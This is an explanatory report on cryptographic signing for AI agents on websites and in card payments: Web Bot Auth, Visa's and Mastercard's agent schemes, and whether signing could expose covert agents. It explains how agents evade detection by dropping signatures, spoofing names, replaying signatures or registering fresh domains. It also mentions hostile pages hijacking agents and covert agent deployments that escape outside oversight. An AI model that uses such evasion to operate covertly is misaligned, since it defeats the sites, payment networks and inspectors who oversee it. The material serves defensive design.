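# Signed identity for AI agents on the web and in payments, and whether it would expose undeclared agents

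## What is a signed agent, and why might signing expose the unsigned ones?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps, such as browsing or buying, towards a goal that someone gave it. For example, a person asks for the cheapest return flight to New York next month, and the agent searches, compares, fills in the forms and pays. That person is the agent's user, and the company or individual who runs the software is its operator. A signed agent proves cryptographically who its operator is when it visits a site or makes a payment. Web companies, card networks and AI developers have built ways for agents to do this since 2025.

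Signed identity is needed because the web developed around human visitors. According to Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, sites could assume that a visitor was one individual, working at human speed, reading for personal use and answerable for their actions. Most of these assumptions fail for agents. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, South (2025) warns that agents often act "indistinguishably from users", which can make it hard to tell afterwards whether the person or the software did something.

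### One request and its two old labels

To open a page, a browser sends the site a request, which names the page and includes headers, lines of text that describe the browser and the request. An agent's browser does the same. One header, the User-Agent, names the software. In May 2025 Cloudflare, a company whose network filters traffic to many websites, gave the example "Mozilla/5.0 Chrome/113.0.0 MyBotCrawler/1.1". It includes Chrome because the agent is driving a copy of Chrome, and the last part is the agent's own name. The request also comes from an IP address, the network address to which the site sends its reply. For years Cloudflare relied mainly on the User-Agent and the IP address to tell a welcome crawler from other automated traffic.

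The name is only text, so anyone can type it. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) fetched pages from the 10,000 most popular sites under Chrome's name and again as "ChatGPT-User", the name of the OpenAI fetcher that reads pages for ChatGPT's users, and changed nothing else. The requests sent as "ChatGPT-User" got the same page on 74% of sites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. By comparison, 0.5% of sites refused requests under a Firefox name, and 5.7% refused those under the name of an unknown research bot. The researchers then had the real fetcher that reads pages for Anthropic's Claude request 326 pages, using an address that Anthropic publishes as its own. It received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to the researchers' imitation of it.

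Many sites, or the network companies in front of them, therefore already refuse requests that claim an AI agent's name without proof. This protects them against impostors, but it also gives an honest agent that cannot prove its name a reason to stop using it. The agent only has to leave Chrome's standard text in the header, and that line will look the same as it would for a person using a browser. Cloudflare reports that agents often do this.

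An IP address is harder to fake, since the reply has to reach the sender. But it identifies a connection, which many parties may use, either at the same time or one after another. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft standard by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, describes a typical case. A cloud company owns a block of addresses and lists them publicly. An agent's operator rents machines there and lists some of the same addresses as its own, though little ties that listing to whoever is renting the machines. When the operator moves on, another customer may get the address. Privacy services also put many people behind one address. An operator can buy its own block, but this takes money and specialist knowledge, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous holder.

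An older fix is for the operator to agree on a secret password with each site. That is practical for a few partners but unworkable for an agent that might visit any site on the web.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature needs no prior agreement. The operator's software generates two linked numbers, a private key that the operator keeps secret and a public key that the operator publishes. To sign a piece of text, the agent's software computes a signature from the text and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the text and the key, and the check fails if even one character of the text has been changed. Deriving the private key from the public one would take impossibly long, so a site can check signatures without being able to create them. A password lacks this protection because the site receives the password when checking it.

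To sign a request, an agent signs part of it and attaches the signature, along with the web address of the key directory, a file where the operator publishes its public keys. The verifier, meaning the site or the network company in front of it, fetches the key and checks the signature. Web Bot Auth, the draft standard that Meunier and Major are writing, defines the format.

According to Meunier and Major, a successful check shows that the signer holds a key published at a particular web address. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A site may know more from other sources. If the directory sits on a well-known company's domain, for example, whoever controls that domain stands behind the key. An operator with a bad reputation can switch to a new web address, and Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this. Their protocol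 "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". Signing is also voluntary, and the draft leaves each site to decide how to treat unsigned requests.

A signature also does not prove that an AI model is at work. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary scripted program can use an agent's authenticated identity just as well.

### Crawlers, cloud agents and local agents

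*The age of agents*, an August 2025 Cloudflare post by Lee, contrasts agents with crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot. A crawler repeatedly fetches and indexes pages for its operator, while an agent follows a user's instructions and may plan a trip in one session and order food in the next. Cloudflare calls software a "signed agent" if users direct it, its platform signs its requests, and it complies with a Cloudflare policy.

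Agents also differ in where they run, which affects what a site can see of them. A cloud agent's browser runs on the operator's servers. Its requests come from the operator's IP addresses, or from those of a firm such as Browserbase that provides remote browsers, and the private key can stay on machines the operator controls. A local agent works inside a browser on the user's own device, so the site sees the user's home IP address, usual browser and quite possibly an account the user has already logged into. Some products are hard to place in either group. The payments company Block designed its open-source agent, Goose, to run locally, yet Lee lists it among the first agents that Cloudflare classified as signed.

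### The argument

An undeclared agent is one that does not identify itself as an agent to the sites or payment systems it uses. Its maker may never have added signing, or may have stopped identifying the agent because it kept being refused. A covert agent is an undeclared agent whose operator intends to hide it. People do not sign their requests either, so a site cannot tell any of these agents from a human visitor by a missing signature alone.

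The idea under test is that widespread signing, together with some means of recognising agents, would bring the covert ones into view. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Honest agents sign. Once signing is cheap and sites treat signed agents better, an operator with nothing to hide will do it.
2. People can be told from agents. A detector, meaning a system that judges from technical traces or behaviour whether a visitor is an agent, gets this right nearly all the time.
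3. An unsigned visitor that looks like an agent is therefore suspect. By premise 2 it is probably not a person, and by premise 1 it is probably not an honest agent.
4. Such visitors will be rare enough for someone to check them, and there is a check that can settle what they are.
5. Sites and payment systems can therefore flag unsigned, agent-like activity and send it for checking, and covert agents will turn up among what they flag.

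An agent's signature would work like a car's number plate. A police officer can reasonably stop a car that has no plates, because nearly all honest drivers fit them and anyone can see that it is a car. On the web, a detector would have to identify an unsigned visitor as an agent.

A flag leads only to a check, which might be a request for more proof or a review by staff, and an innocent visitor who passes loses only a little time. The argument therefore holds even if the detector makes some mistakes. How many mistakes are acceptable depends on how common covert agents are among other visitors.

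### Who would want this

Many websites want the business that shopping and travel agents bring, but not the scrapers and card thieves who use similar software. Signing already helps them recognize the agents they want. The web firewall from AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, had a rule that blocked unverified AI bots, and AWS changed it to let agents with a verified signature through by default. A flag for unsigned agents would also help websites identify agents that don't declare themselves.

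Payment firms have more at stake per visit. When a cardholder disputes a charge, the firm needs to know whether the cardholder made the purchase, an agent made it with permission, or somebody else's software made it with a stolen card.

A third, non-commercial group consists of governments, treaty inspectors or researchers who want to know whether an AI developer is secretly running autonomous agents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that public information could reveal deployments that break an agreement, for instance through their economic, scientific or military effects, but that these effects could be slow to appear if the violator used its AI only within one organisation, say for AI research. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) look for outward signs of AI systems operating beyond human control. From the literature and interviews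 with 14 practitioners, they list twelve, including transcripts that users post online and network traffic to the companies that host large models. They also find that outsiders can see less as agents move from the cloud to users' own machines.

A missing signature is not among those twelve traces, but it would be useful to this group because other people's websites would hold the record, and no one would need the developer's cooperation to collect it. The inspector's problem is still harder than the shopkeeper's. A shop gains from catching most of a large number of nuisance agents, while an inspector may be looking for a single operator with good engineers and strong reasons to stay hidden.

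### Where the idea comes from

Most of the parts appear in three papers by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and various co-authors. The first two predate Web Bot Auth by about a year.

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues assessed three measures to help societies know where, why, how and by whom agents are used: identifiers attached to what an agent does, real-time monitoring, and logs. An operator who runs an agent privately could skip all three, so they looked to the services that agents need. A bank, for example, could restrict agents that carry no identifier from a trusted provider. Because an agent could avoid this restriction by using the site as a person would, instead of through the interface meant for software, they suggested tools for detecting disguised AI activity, similar to CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to admit people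 and block software), or proof of human identity for high-risk actions. They also counted agents that a developer uses only internally as deployed, so outsiders might need to know about those too. They did not urge adoption of these measures, partly because refusing unidentified agents could push users towards a few approved providers.

Five months later, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, described what an identifier might contain. Each instance of a system, roughly one chat session, would get its own ID, linked to information such as safety documentation and past incidents, and a digital signature would guard against forgery. Web Bot Auth's identifier is much less specific, because it is the web address that publishes the keys, and many sessions can share it. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent creates sub-agents at several providers to make scam calls. Each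 sub-agent's ID points back to its parent, so investigators can follow the links to the person responsible. A scammer could choose a provider that issues no IDs, so the paper suggests that the telephone company should require one before connecting the call. On websites, visitors that failed CAPTCHA-like tests would have to show an ID or accept restrictions. Even so, the paper recommends only limited experiments, in settings such as large payments, and says that systems without IDs should still be able to use services.

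In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) made IDs part of a larger scheme. They proposed binding each agent to a legally responsible person or company, which they compare with number plates. They also proposed agent channels, separate entrances with looser speed limits to give agents a reason to use them. A service without such a channel could watch for visitors who act faster than the average person, then monitor them more closely or restrict what they can do. They note that a site that also deals with ordinary programs cannot demand an ID from every non-human visitor, because those programs have none. CAPTCHA-like tests might pick out agents for a time, provided that agents behave differently enough from both people and other bots.

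Under these proposals, a service would treat a missing identifier mainly as a reason to refuse, slow or watch a visitor. The argument tested here is that a missing identifier is also evidence about the operator, and that this evidence should grow stronger as more honest agents sign.

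## How does a website check an agent's signature?

Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general method for signing web requests. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, published that method as RFC 9421 in February 2024. RFC 9421 gives signers many options for what to sign and how. Web Bot Auth narrows those options for bots and agents, and adds a way for a site to find the public key of an agent that has never visited before.

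Thibault Meunier, an engineer at Cloudflare, began the work alone. The second version of his draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025), is dated 7 May 2025, eight days before Cloudflare announced the idea on its blog. Cloudflare was accepting signatures as proof of a bot's identity by July 2025, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), an article for the marketing trade site PPC Land. The IETF did not approve a working group until October 2025, and by then Visa and Mastercard were building payment schemes on the same foundation. Meunier and Major later merged the separate drafts of the rules for requests and key directories into one document, which the working group adopted on 1 September 2026. It is still a draft, and this version expires in March 2027.

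### Making and publishing a key

An operator first makes a key pair. In Cloudflare's guide for bot operators, one command in the free program OpenSSL creates the private key, a second extracts the public key, and another tool converts the public key into JSON Web Key format, a short structured text that other software can read. Anyone can then compute the key's thumbprint, a 43-character string that serves as its identifier. Because the thumbprint is computed from the key, an operator cannot choose it, and two different keys will in practice never share one.

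Next, the operator publishes the public key in a key directory at a fixed address on its domain. For an operator that owns agent.example, the address is:

```
https://agent.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory
```

By convention, websites reserve addresses that begin with ".well-known" for purposes like this, and whoever runs the domain controls what appears there. The directory is a short text file that lists one or more keys and, optionally, the dates between which each is valid. In Meunier and Major's example, those dates are 30 days apart, and a verifier may keep its copy of the file for a day before fetching it again. The operator must serve the file over HTTPS, which assures the verifier that it came from that domain.

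Meunier and Major also recommend that the server sign the directory once for each public key it lists, using the matching private key. These signatures show that the keys' holders took part in publishing the list, and they stop anyone from copying the file to another domain and presenting it as their own. Cloudflare requires these signatures. Operators must also submit the directory's address through a form and pass a review before Cloudflare treats their requests as verified.

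That last requirement departs from one of the draft's aims, that an agent and a site should need no earlier contact. A site that checks signatures itself can still accept an agent it has never heard of. Sites behind Cloudflare rely on its list of registered bots, unless they ask Cloudflare to switch off its check and then do their own.

An operator needs a domain name, a small file and some engineering time to set up signing. This supports the assumption that signing can become cheap enough for every honest operator, though it is equally cheap for dishonest ones.

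### A signed request, line by line

Suppose that the agent of agent.example is looking for flights at shop.example. Under the September 2026 draft, its request could look like this, with the key's identifier and the signature shortened and the long header broken over several lines:

```
GET /flights?to=NYC HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 Chrome/140.0.0
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
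Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1796083200;
                 expires=1796083260;
                 keyid="kF3x...9aQ8";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Jq7c...b2Qg==:
```

The first three lines give the page, the site and the name of the software, and would be the same without a signature. Here the User-Agent is Chrome's standard text. An agent may want to send that text so that pages display properly, and with a signature it can do so and still identify itself.

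`Signature-Agent` gives the address where the verifier can find the public key. The label `sig1` ties the three signature headers together, which matters when a request carries more than one signature.

`Signature-Input` describes the signature. The brackets list the parts of the request that it covers. `@authority` means the name of the site, and the other entry is the address in `Signature-Agent`. Every signature must cover that address, together with either the site's name or the full address of the page. Four required fields follow:

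- `created` is the time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970. The number here is midnight, Greenwich time, on 1 December 2026.
- `expires` is the time after which a verifier should reject the signature, here one minute later.
- `keyid` is the thumbprint of the key, which tells the verifier which key in the directory to use.
- `tag` is always "web-bot-auth". It separates these signatures from any that the same software makes for other purposes.

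`Signature` holds the signature itself, written out as text.

To produce it, the agent's software puts together the following text and signs it with the private key. The last entry is a single line in reality:

```
"@authority": shop.example
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agent.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796083200;expires=1796083260;
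    keyid="kF3x...9aQ8";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The verifier builds its own copy of this text from the request it received, since the agent does not send it, and checks whether the signature matches. If somebody copied the three headers into a request to bank.example, the verifier's copy would have "bank.example" on the first line and the check would fail. It would also fail if somebody changed the expiry time or substituted another directory. But changing "/flights" to "/checkout" would not affect the check, because the signed text does not include the page's path.

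An agent can sign more than the minimum, such as the method (whether the request reads a page or submits data), the path (the page's address within the site) or the full address including search terms. None of these covers the body of a request, such as the contents of a submitted form. To protect the body, the agent must compute a digest of it, send the digest in another header and sign that header too. Meunier and Major leave this optional. Most automated requests only read pages, and a mandatory digest would force agents to hold each body in memory before sending it.

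OpenAI's agent signs more than the minimum. *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*, a guide from Castle, which sells bot detection, reproduces the headers of a request from the agent in August 2025. The signature covers the method, the path, the site's name and the directory address (chatgpt.com), and is valid for an hour.

OpenAI's request gives the directory address as plain text, without a label. The draft used this format until a 2026 revision. Signers must now use the labelled form, but verifiers may still accept the older one. Cloudflare's guide follows the older format and lists the `key` parameter, shown in the example above, among those that make verification fail. An agent that followed the September draft exactly would therefore fail the check that Cloudflare describes.

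### What the verifier does

With the RFC's procedure slightly simplified, the verifier works through these steps:

1. It reads the three headers. If they are malformed, it may refuse the request.
2. It looks at the tag, and may ignore signatures made for other purposes.
3. It looks for the key named in `keyid` among the keys it has already obtained from the address in `Signature-Agent`. If it has none, it may fetch the directory.
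4. It builds the signed text and checks the signature against it with the public key.
5. It checks that the signature has not expired.
6. If everything fits, it attributes the request to that address, and the site applies whatever rule it has for the address.

Step 3 carries some risk because the sender chooses the address. An attacker could name a machine inside the verifier's own network, or a server that sends an enormous file very slowly. Meunier and Major advise verifiers to limit the file size, the number of keys and the waiting time, and to refuse internal addresses. The address is an unverified claim until the verifier has tied the key to it, and a site must not base any decision on it before then.

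Checking a signed request can end in three ways. The request is "verified" if the signature and the key are both good. It is "invalid" if something fails, for instance because the signature does not match the text or has expired. It is "unverified" if the verifier lacks the information to decide, perhaps because the directory is offline or the key is unknown. Meunier and Major hold that a verifier learns nothing about the sender from a request without a signature.

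Unverified requests need their own category because an honest operator's web server can fail. Every agent that depends on the operator's key directory may then become unverified at about the same time, at each site whose stored copy has expired. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat an unverified result as one signal among others and to handle the request with their usual bot defences. They also say that if the directory loads but no longer lists a key, the verifier must stop accepting that key. If the directory does not load, the verifier keeps the keys it has, because otherwise a brief outage would cancel an operator's keys everywhere.

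A site that flags unsigned agents will therefore sometimes receive requests from some honest agents whose signatures it cannot check. It can tell these requests from unsigned ones because they still carry the signature headers. A covert agent could imitate them by naming a directory that does not work, but it gains nothing if the site follows the advice and puts such requests through its ordinary checks.

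A site can also ask for a missing signature by refusing the request and describing the signature it wants in an `Accept-Signature` header. An agent that can sign can then try again.

### Reusing a captured signature

The signature in the example covers the site's name but not the page. For one minute, anyone who obtains the three headers can attach them to any request to shop.example, including one that submits a form, and the request will appear to come from agent.example. This is a replay attack. HTTPS hides the headers from other people on the network, so the attacker would need to read them somewhere the request is not encrypted, such as in a log file or at a proxy between the agent and the site.

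An operator can limit the damage by signing the request's method and path and making the signature expire soon. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours. Cloudflare advises that a minute is often enough for a request to arrive.

A stronger defence is a nonce, a random value that the agent includes in the signed text. The verifier records each nonce and refuses any it has seen before. This is hard for a large network, because all of its machines have to share one record, and each has to look up and store the nonce in a single step. Otherwise, two copies of a request that reach different machines at the same moment would both pass. Meunier and Major let each verifier decide whether to require nonces. According to Rijo, Cloudflare does not check them for replays, so only the expiry time and the covered parts limit replays there.

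Operators themselves also have reasons to reuse signatures. Compression lets a browser send a repeated header once on an open connection and then refer back to it, but each new signature has to be sent in full. Signing and checking every request also takes computing time. Meunier and Major still advise against using one signature for many requests, because it works like a password until it expires. A busy site can instead check one signature and give the agent a temporary pass for later requests, though someone could steal the pass too.

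Replay is a fairly small problem for telling agents apart. An impostor who replays an honest agent's signature can pass as that agent, but only at one site and, if the operator follows Cloudflare's advice, only for about a minute.

### Replacing a key, and losing one

A site recognises an agent by the address of its directory, so the operator can change keys without losing the reputation it has built up. The operator adds the new key to the directory ahead of time, keeps the old one listed until it expires, and then removes it.

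A stolen private key is more serious, because the draft gives operators no way to revoke a key, that is, to tell verifiers that it is no longer valid. The operator can only remove the key from the directory. Each verifier will keep accepting it until its stored copy expires, which could take a day with the setting in Meunier and Major's example. They describe short signature lifetimes as the only faster measure. These help if someone has captured signatures, but a thief who has the key can keep making new signatures with the current time on them. A site that notices the abuse could block the address, but that would also block the honest agent.

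### Why the verifier needs both the address and the key

Meunier and Major forbid a verifier that stores thousands of keys from finding the right one by its thumbprint alone, because that would let an attacker take another agent's name.

The attacker would first publish a key at attacker.example and send a correctly signed request, so that the verifier fetches and stores the key. The attacker would then sign a second request with the same key, but put "https://agent.example" in `Signature-Agent`. The signature would be valid because it covers the false address. A verifier that looks up keys by thumbprint would find the attacker's key in its store, confirm the signature and record a visit from agent.example.

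The real operator of agent.example could not detect this. The verifier already had a key that worked, so it never fetched the real directory, and changes the operator made there would have no effect.

The attack fails if the verifier looks up the address and the key as a pair. The verifier has no record that agent.example publishes the attacker's key, so it fetches the directory and does not find the key there. It can then attribute the request, at most, to whoever holds that key.

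The same rule applies when two domains publish an identical key. A site that trusts the key under one domain has no reason to trust it under the other. If a new bot registers with a key that is already in Cloudflare's database, Cloudflare arranges a replacement.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature links a request only to the address that publishes the key. By default, that address is the fixed directory, which the domain's owner controls. But the draft also lets `Signature-Agent` point to a key file, or to a description of the agent that includes its keys, anywhere on a domain. HTTPS confirms which domain a file came from, but not who was allowed to put it there. So on a service that hosts files for its users, any user might be able to publish a key at an address that begins with the service's name.

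Even the fixed directory identifies only a domain, and a site may know nothing at all about one that somebody registered yesterday.

This is enough for many purposes. A site can limit how fast the holder of an address makes requests, block it, or group its visits in a log without knowing who it is. According to Meunier and Major, a site needs the domain's name when it relies on information attached to that name. An example is robots.txt, the file where a site lists the pages that named crawlers should avoid.

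The signature doesn't record the user's permission, so an agent's signature would be equally valid on a legitimate purchase and on one made from a stolen account. Meunier and Major leave authenticating human users out of the protocol, and they warn against giving individual people their own keys, because sites could use the keys to track them.

Flagging unsigned agents would not catch a covert operator that signs its requests. The operator could register an unremarkable domain, publish a key and present its agent as a price-comparison bot, and its signatures would be valid. If the site blocked that domain, the operator could move to another. To catch such agents, a site would also have to be suspicious of unfamiliar signers, including every honest newcomer.

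### Two signatures on one request

More than one company may handle a request before it reaches the site. Meunier and Major give the example of Alice, whose agent opens a page through a remote browser that another company runs. The agent signs the request's method, the site's name, the path and its own directory address. The browser company then signs the same method, name and path, along with its own directory address and the agent's signature headers. The site checks each signature separately, using a key from that signer's directory.

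The browser company may sign the agent's signature only if it also signs everything that signature covers. The agent's `Signature-Input` header lists the names of the covered parts, such as "path", but not their contents. If the browser company signed that header but not the path itself, someone could move all the headers to a request for a different page. The agent's signature would then fail, but the browser company's would still be valid, and the company would seem to have forwarded a request it never saw. If the browser has altered anything the agent signed, it must add only its own signature, without covering the agent's.

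With both signatures, a site could block one customer of a remote-browser company and still admit the others. The signatures do not show that Alice's agent authorised the browser company to act for it, or that Alice authorised the agent. Meunier and Major expect a separate document to cover delegation.

### Agent cards and registries

An address and a key reveal little about a visitor, so Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), of Cloudflare and Amazon, propose in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* that operators also publish a description of each agent. Their proposal is an individual draft, last revised in October 2026, that the working group has not adopted.

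The description, called a card, is a structured text file. It can include the agent's name, a contact address, a link to its keys, the User-Agent text it sends, why it collects data and how many requests a site should expect. The sample card describes a bot that collects cat pictures for a search service, making an average of ten requests a second and a maximum of a hundred. The card includes no commitment to obey robots.txt.

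One field, `trigger`, comes close to separating agents from other bots. Its value is "fetcher" if a user initiates the requests and "crawler" if the software scans sites on its own. An AI agent sent to buy shoes would be a fetcher, but so would a simple script that downloads a page when its owner clicks a button. No field records whether an AI model is choosing the steps. An operator could mention this in the free text, but a site could not use the standard fields to count the AI agents among its signed visitors.

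Operators write their own cards, and Guerreiro and colleagues forbid sites from treating the contents as verified behaviour. A card can still be useful because a site can compare it with what the agent does. For example, if the card lists a limit of ten requests a second and the site receives a thousand, the site can tell that the agent isn't behaving as described.

In the same proposal, a registry is a plain list of directories and cards, usually one web address per line. Anyone can publish one, openly or for selected readers, and a site can load it to get a starting set of agents to recognise. The draft defines the list's format but not how its publisher decides whom to include. A publisher that investigated operators before listing them would resemble the trusted providers of identifiers that Chan and colleagues had in mind, but the format does not require such checks.

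The two drafts also do not match yet. Guerreiro and colleagues write that the current protocol prohibits the parameter a request would use to point to a card, and they assume that a later version will allow it, but Meunier and Major's September text already allows it.

### Telling apart the users behind one agent

All of a popular agent's users may arrive at a shop's site under one directory address. If one of them makes fraudulent purchases, the shop must either block the agent and lose the agent's other users as customers, or put up with the fraud. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) treats this as part of a wider problem, in which the agent stands between a site and its users and the site can no longer see them.

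According to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare argues that a site should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a person who comes through an agent, just as if that person had visited directly. To support this, it has introduced a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account without affecting the agent's other users. In the same week, Cloudflare published *See the agents, set the terms* (2026), which presents tools for site owners to see and manage visits by personal agents.

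A hash is a calculation that turns a piece of data into a fixed string that is hard to reverse. The name therefore suggests that the site sees a code that stays the same for each account, but not the account holder's name or email address. The site could ban the code after a fraudulent purchase, or limit how much the account can buy.

This relies on the agent's operator, since only the operator knows which of its users gave an instruction. An operator could defeat the scheme by issuing new codes to banned users, and a user might defeat it by opening a second account. If a user has the same code everywhere, sites could compare records and follow that person across the web. Meunier and Major warn about this kind of tracking when they advise against long-lived identifiers. Using a different code for each site would prevent it.

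Cloudflare's proposals mainly concern cloud agents, and the company discusses agents on a user's own device separately. According to Rijo, Cloudflare has also announced a coalition for "Trusted Agent Delegation" that will take the work to standards bodies, including the IETF, but has not named the members.

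## How do card networks identify a purchase made by an agent?

Card networks rely on two separate signals to identify an agent's purchase. The agent signs its web requests, so the shop can tell that an approved agent is visiting. It also pays with a substitute card number reserved for agents, so the network and the cardholder's bank can tell that an agent is paying. An agent can send only one of these signals, or neither, so the shop, the network or the bank may not know that an agent was involved.

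### An ordinary online card payment

A cardholder types a card number, expiry date and security code into a merchant's checkout form. The merchant's payment processor sends these details and the price to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard. The network passes the request to the issuing bank, which gave the cardholder the card. The bank checks that the account can cover the price and that the purchase doesn't look fraudulent. The bank's answer returns by the same route within a few seconds, and the money moves later.

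Nobody can inspect a physical card online, so merchants and banks use other checks. They may compare the billing address the buyer enters with the one the bank holds. In 3-D Secure, the bank asks the cardholder to confirm the purchase, for example in its app or with a texted code. If the cardholder later disputes the purchase, the bank can issue a chargeback, which reverses the payment and recovers the money from the merchant's side.

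The card details do not show who filled in the form, because a person, a browser's autofill and an AI agent would all enter the same card number, expiry date and security code.

### How a token replaces the card number

A token is a substitute card number that the network issues. It has the same format as a real card number, so an ordinary checkout form accepts it. According to Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, the processor sends the token to the network, which exchanges it for the real card details before the request reaches the bank. The merchant never sees the real number. A token may also be limited to one use, one merchant or a set period, so a thief who copies it gains little.

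Card networks used tokens long before shopping agents existed. Visa issues them for contactless payments by phone and for cards that merchants keep on file. By July 2026 nearly 60% of Visa's e-commerce transactions worldwide used tokens, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Expands Money Movement as Card Spending Accelerates*. A token therefore identifies a purchase as an agent's only if the network issued it for an agent. The network issues each of these agentic tokens for a particular agent to use on a cardholder's behalf, within set limits.

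### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa (2025) introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, on 14 October 2025. The protocol covers the information an agent sends to a merchant, while tokens are part of a wider Visa programme called Intelligent Commerce.

An agent's developer first needs Visa's approval. Mastercard's guide, which also covers Visa and American Express, lists what the networks check. The agent must confirm the consumer's identity and get explicit permission before it buys. It must pay with tokens and never handle the real card number, record accurately what the consumer asked for, and follow privacy rules.

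The developer then registers the agent's public key. Lohe and Allen write in *Securing agentic commerce*, a Cloudflare post about the two card schemes, that Visa and Mastercard would begin by hosting their own key directories. A valid signature from a key in Visa's directory also proves that Visa has approved the agent, so a merchant can rely on Visa's judgement of a developer it doesn't know.

As the agent reaches the checkout, its signature header could look like this, with the key's identifier and the random value shortened:

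```
Signature-Input: sig2=("@authority" "@path");
                 created=1796083200;
                 expires=1796083500;
                 keyid="pR4t...7LmA";
                 alg="ed25519";
                 nonce="Zk81...u0Q=";
                 tag="agent-payer-auth"
```

The tag shows that the agent intends to pay. While the agent was looking at products, the tag would have been "agent-browser-auth". The signature must cover the page's path and include a nonce, both of which Web Bot Auth leaves optional. Lohe and Allen say that Cloudflare does reject repeated nonces for these agents.

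The card networks' format builds on the Web Bot Auth draft but omits two of its requirements, the tag "web-bot-auth" and a signature that covers the directory's address. Software written for the general standard can therefore miss a shopping agent's signature. Mastercard's guide warns merchants that Cloudflare's library for checking signatures accepts only the general tag by default. The sample code it offers instead accepts Visa's two tags but not Mastercard's, so a merchant who copied it unchanged would reject every signature that uses Mastercard's tag. The guide also tells merchants to refuse any signature valid for more than eight minutes, but the signature in its example is valid for an hour.

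These early problems are probably temporary, but they matter because Mastercard's guide treats a faulty signature more harshly than a missing one. A request with no payment-network tag goes through the merchant's normal rules for bots. If the tag is there but the merchant cannot fetch the key, the merchant should block the request under the guide's checklist, so an honest agent could do better by leaving its signature off. Meunier and Major would instead have the site run its ordinary checks when the key cannot be fetched.

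Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes checking the signature as the merchant's main task. Most merchants would leave this to the company whose network carries traffic to their site. The reason, according to Visa's *From bot to buyer*, is that the more than 175 million merchant locations that accept its cards could not each build a connection to every new AI platform.

#### What the merchant learns about the consumer

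An approved agent can attach a second signed record that identifies its user. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* sets out the record's fields for both Visa and Mastercard. Visa's version contains an ID token, which is a short statement signed by Visa that identifies the consumer and is not used for payment. The record may also include details of the device, the location or a loyalty scheme. The agent signs the record with the key it used for the web request and includes the same nonce, so an attacker cannot attach the record to another request.

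The merchant compares the two nonces, verifies the signature and checks that the ID token has not expired. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*, the public code repository, suggests that the merchant can then look up the customer and apply a loyalty discount, or use the data to fill in forms. This is one way for the merchant to tell apart the many users of a popular agent. Cloudflare's Hashed User ID addresses the same problem.

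#### What the merchant checks at payment

At the checkout, the agent fills in the usual card fields with a token. It also sends a signed payment record that contains a hash of the card number, expiry date and security code it meant to enter. The merchant hashes the details that arrived in the form and compares the two hashes. If they differ, Mastercard tells the merchant to decline the payment. A mismatch may mean that a malicious script on the page changed the number or that the agent made a typing error.

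The agent's signature shows only that an approved agent sent the card details and that nobody has changed them since. Mastercard writes that a valid payment record confirms that the agent may pay on the consumer's behalf. But unless the consumer has also signed a mandate, a record of what the agent may buy, the merchant is relying on the network's vetting of the agent as evidence of the consumer's permission.

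### Mastercard Agent Pay

Mastercard launched Agent Pay in April 2025 and presented its agentic tokens as an extension of the tokens already used for contactless phone payments (Mastercard, 2025). The rules for merchants followed on 14 October, the same day as Visa's protocol. Fourez (2025), Mastercard's chief digital officer, explains these rules in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*.

Mastercard registers and verifies each agent before it can make a payment, and gives it a unique identity. The agent signs its requests much as a Visa-approved agent does, but its key is in Mastercard's directory and it uses a single tag, "Agent-pay-auth", for both browsing and buying.

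A purchase then runs as follows:

1. The consumer proves their identity to the agent's platform, often with a fingerprint or face scan on their own device, and authorises the agent to buy.
2. The platform asks Mastercard for a token that represents the consumer's card.
3. The agent finds the product and enters the token in the merchant's ordinary card fields. Fourez calls this specially formatted token a Dynamic Token Verification Code.
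4. The merchant's processor sends it to Mastercard, which exchanges it for the real card details and passes the request to the bank.

The agent never holds the card number, so an attacker who takes control of the agent can't steal it.

The token may carry limits on the merchant, the amount and the time. If it has a $100 limit, the payment system can refuse a larger purchase even if the agent misreads the user's instructions or a hostile web page causes it to ignore them. The limit cannot prevent a bad purchase for less than $100, such as the wrong shoes for $90.

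Merchants that connect more closely to Agent Pay can also receive what Fourez calls purchase intent data. The data lists the contents of the basket, the spending limit and how long the permission lasts, and shows whether the consumer took part in the purchase or left it to the agent. The merchant can keep it as evidence in case of a dispute.

The issuing bank recognises an agent's purchase by its token. Mastercard forbids agents to use a card that the consumer has saved with a merchant, even if the agent has logged in to the consumer's account. With a saved card, the bank could not tell that an agent was paying, and neither the bank nor the network could apply the controls meant for agents. Mastercard says merchants need not act on this rule because the agents themselves follow it. The rule therefore restrains only agents that have joined the scheme, and an agent outside it can still pay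 with a saved card.

### One purchase, made two ways

Suppose that Maya asks an agent to buy running shoes for at most $100, and it finds a pair for $90 at shop.example.

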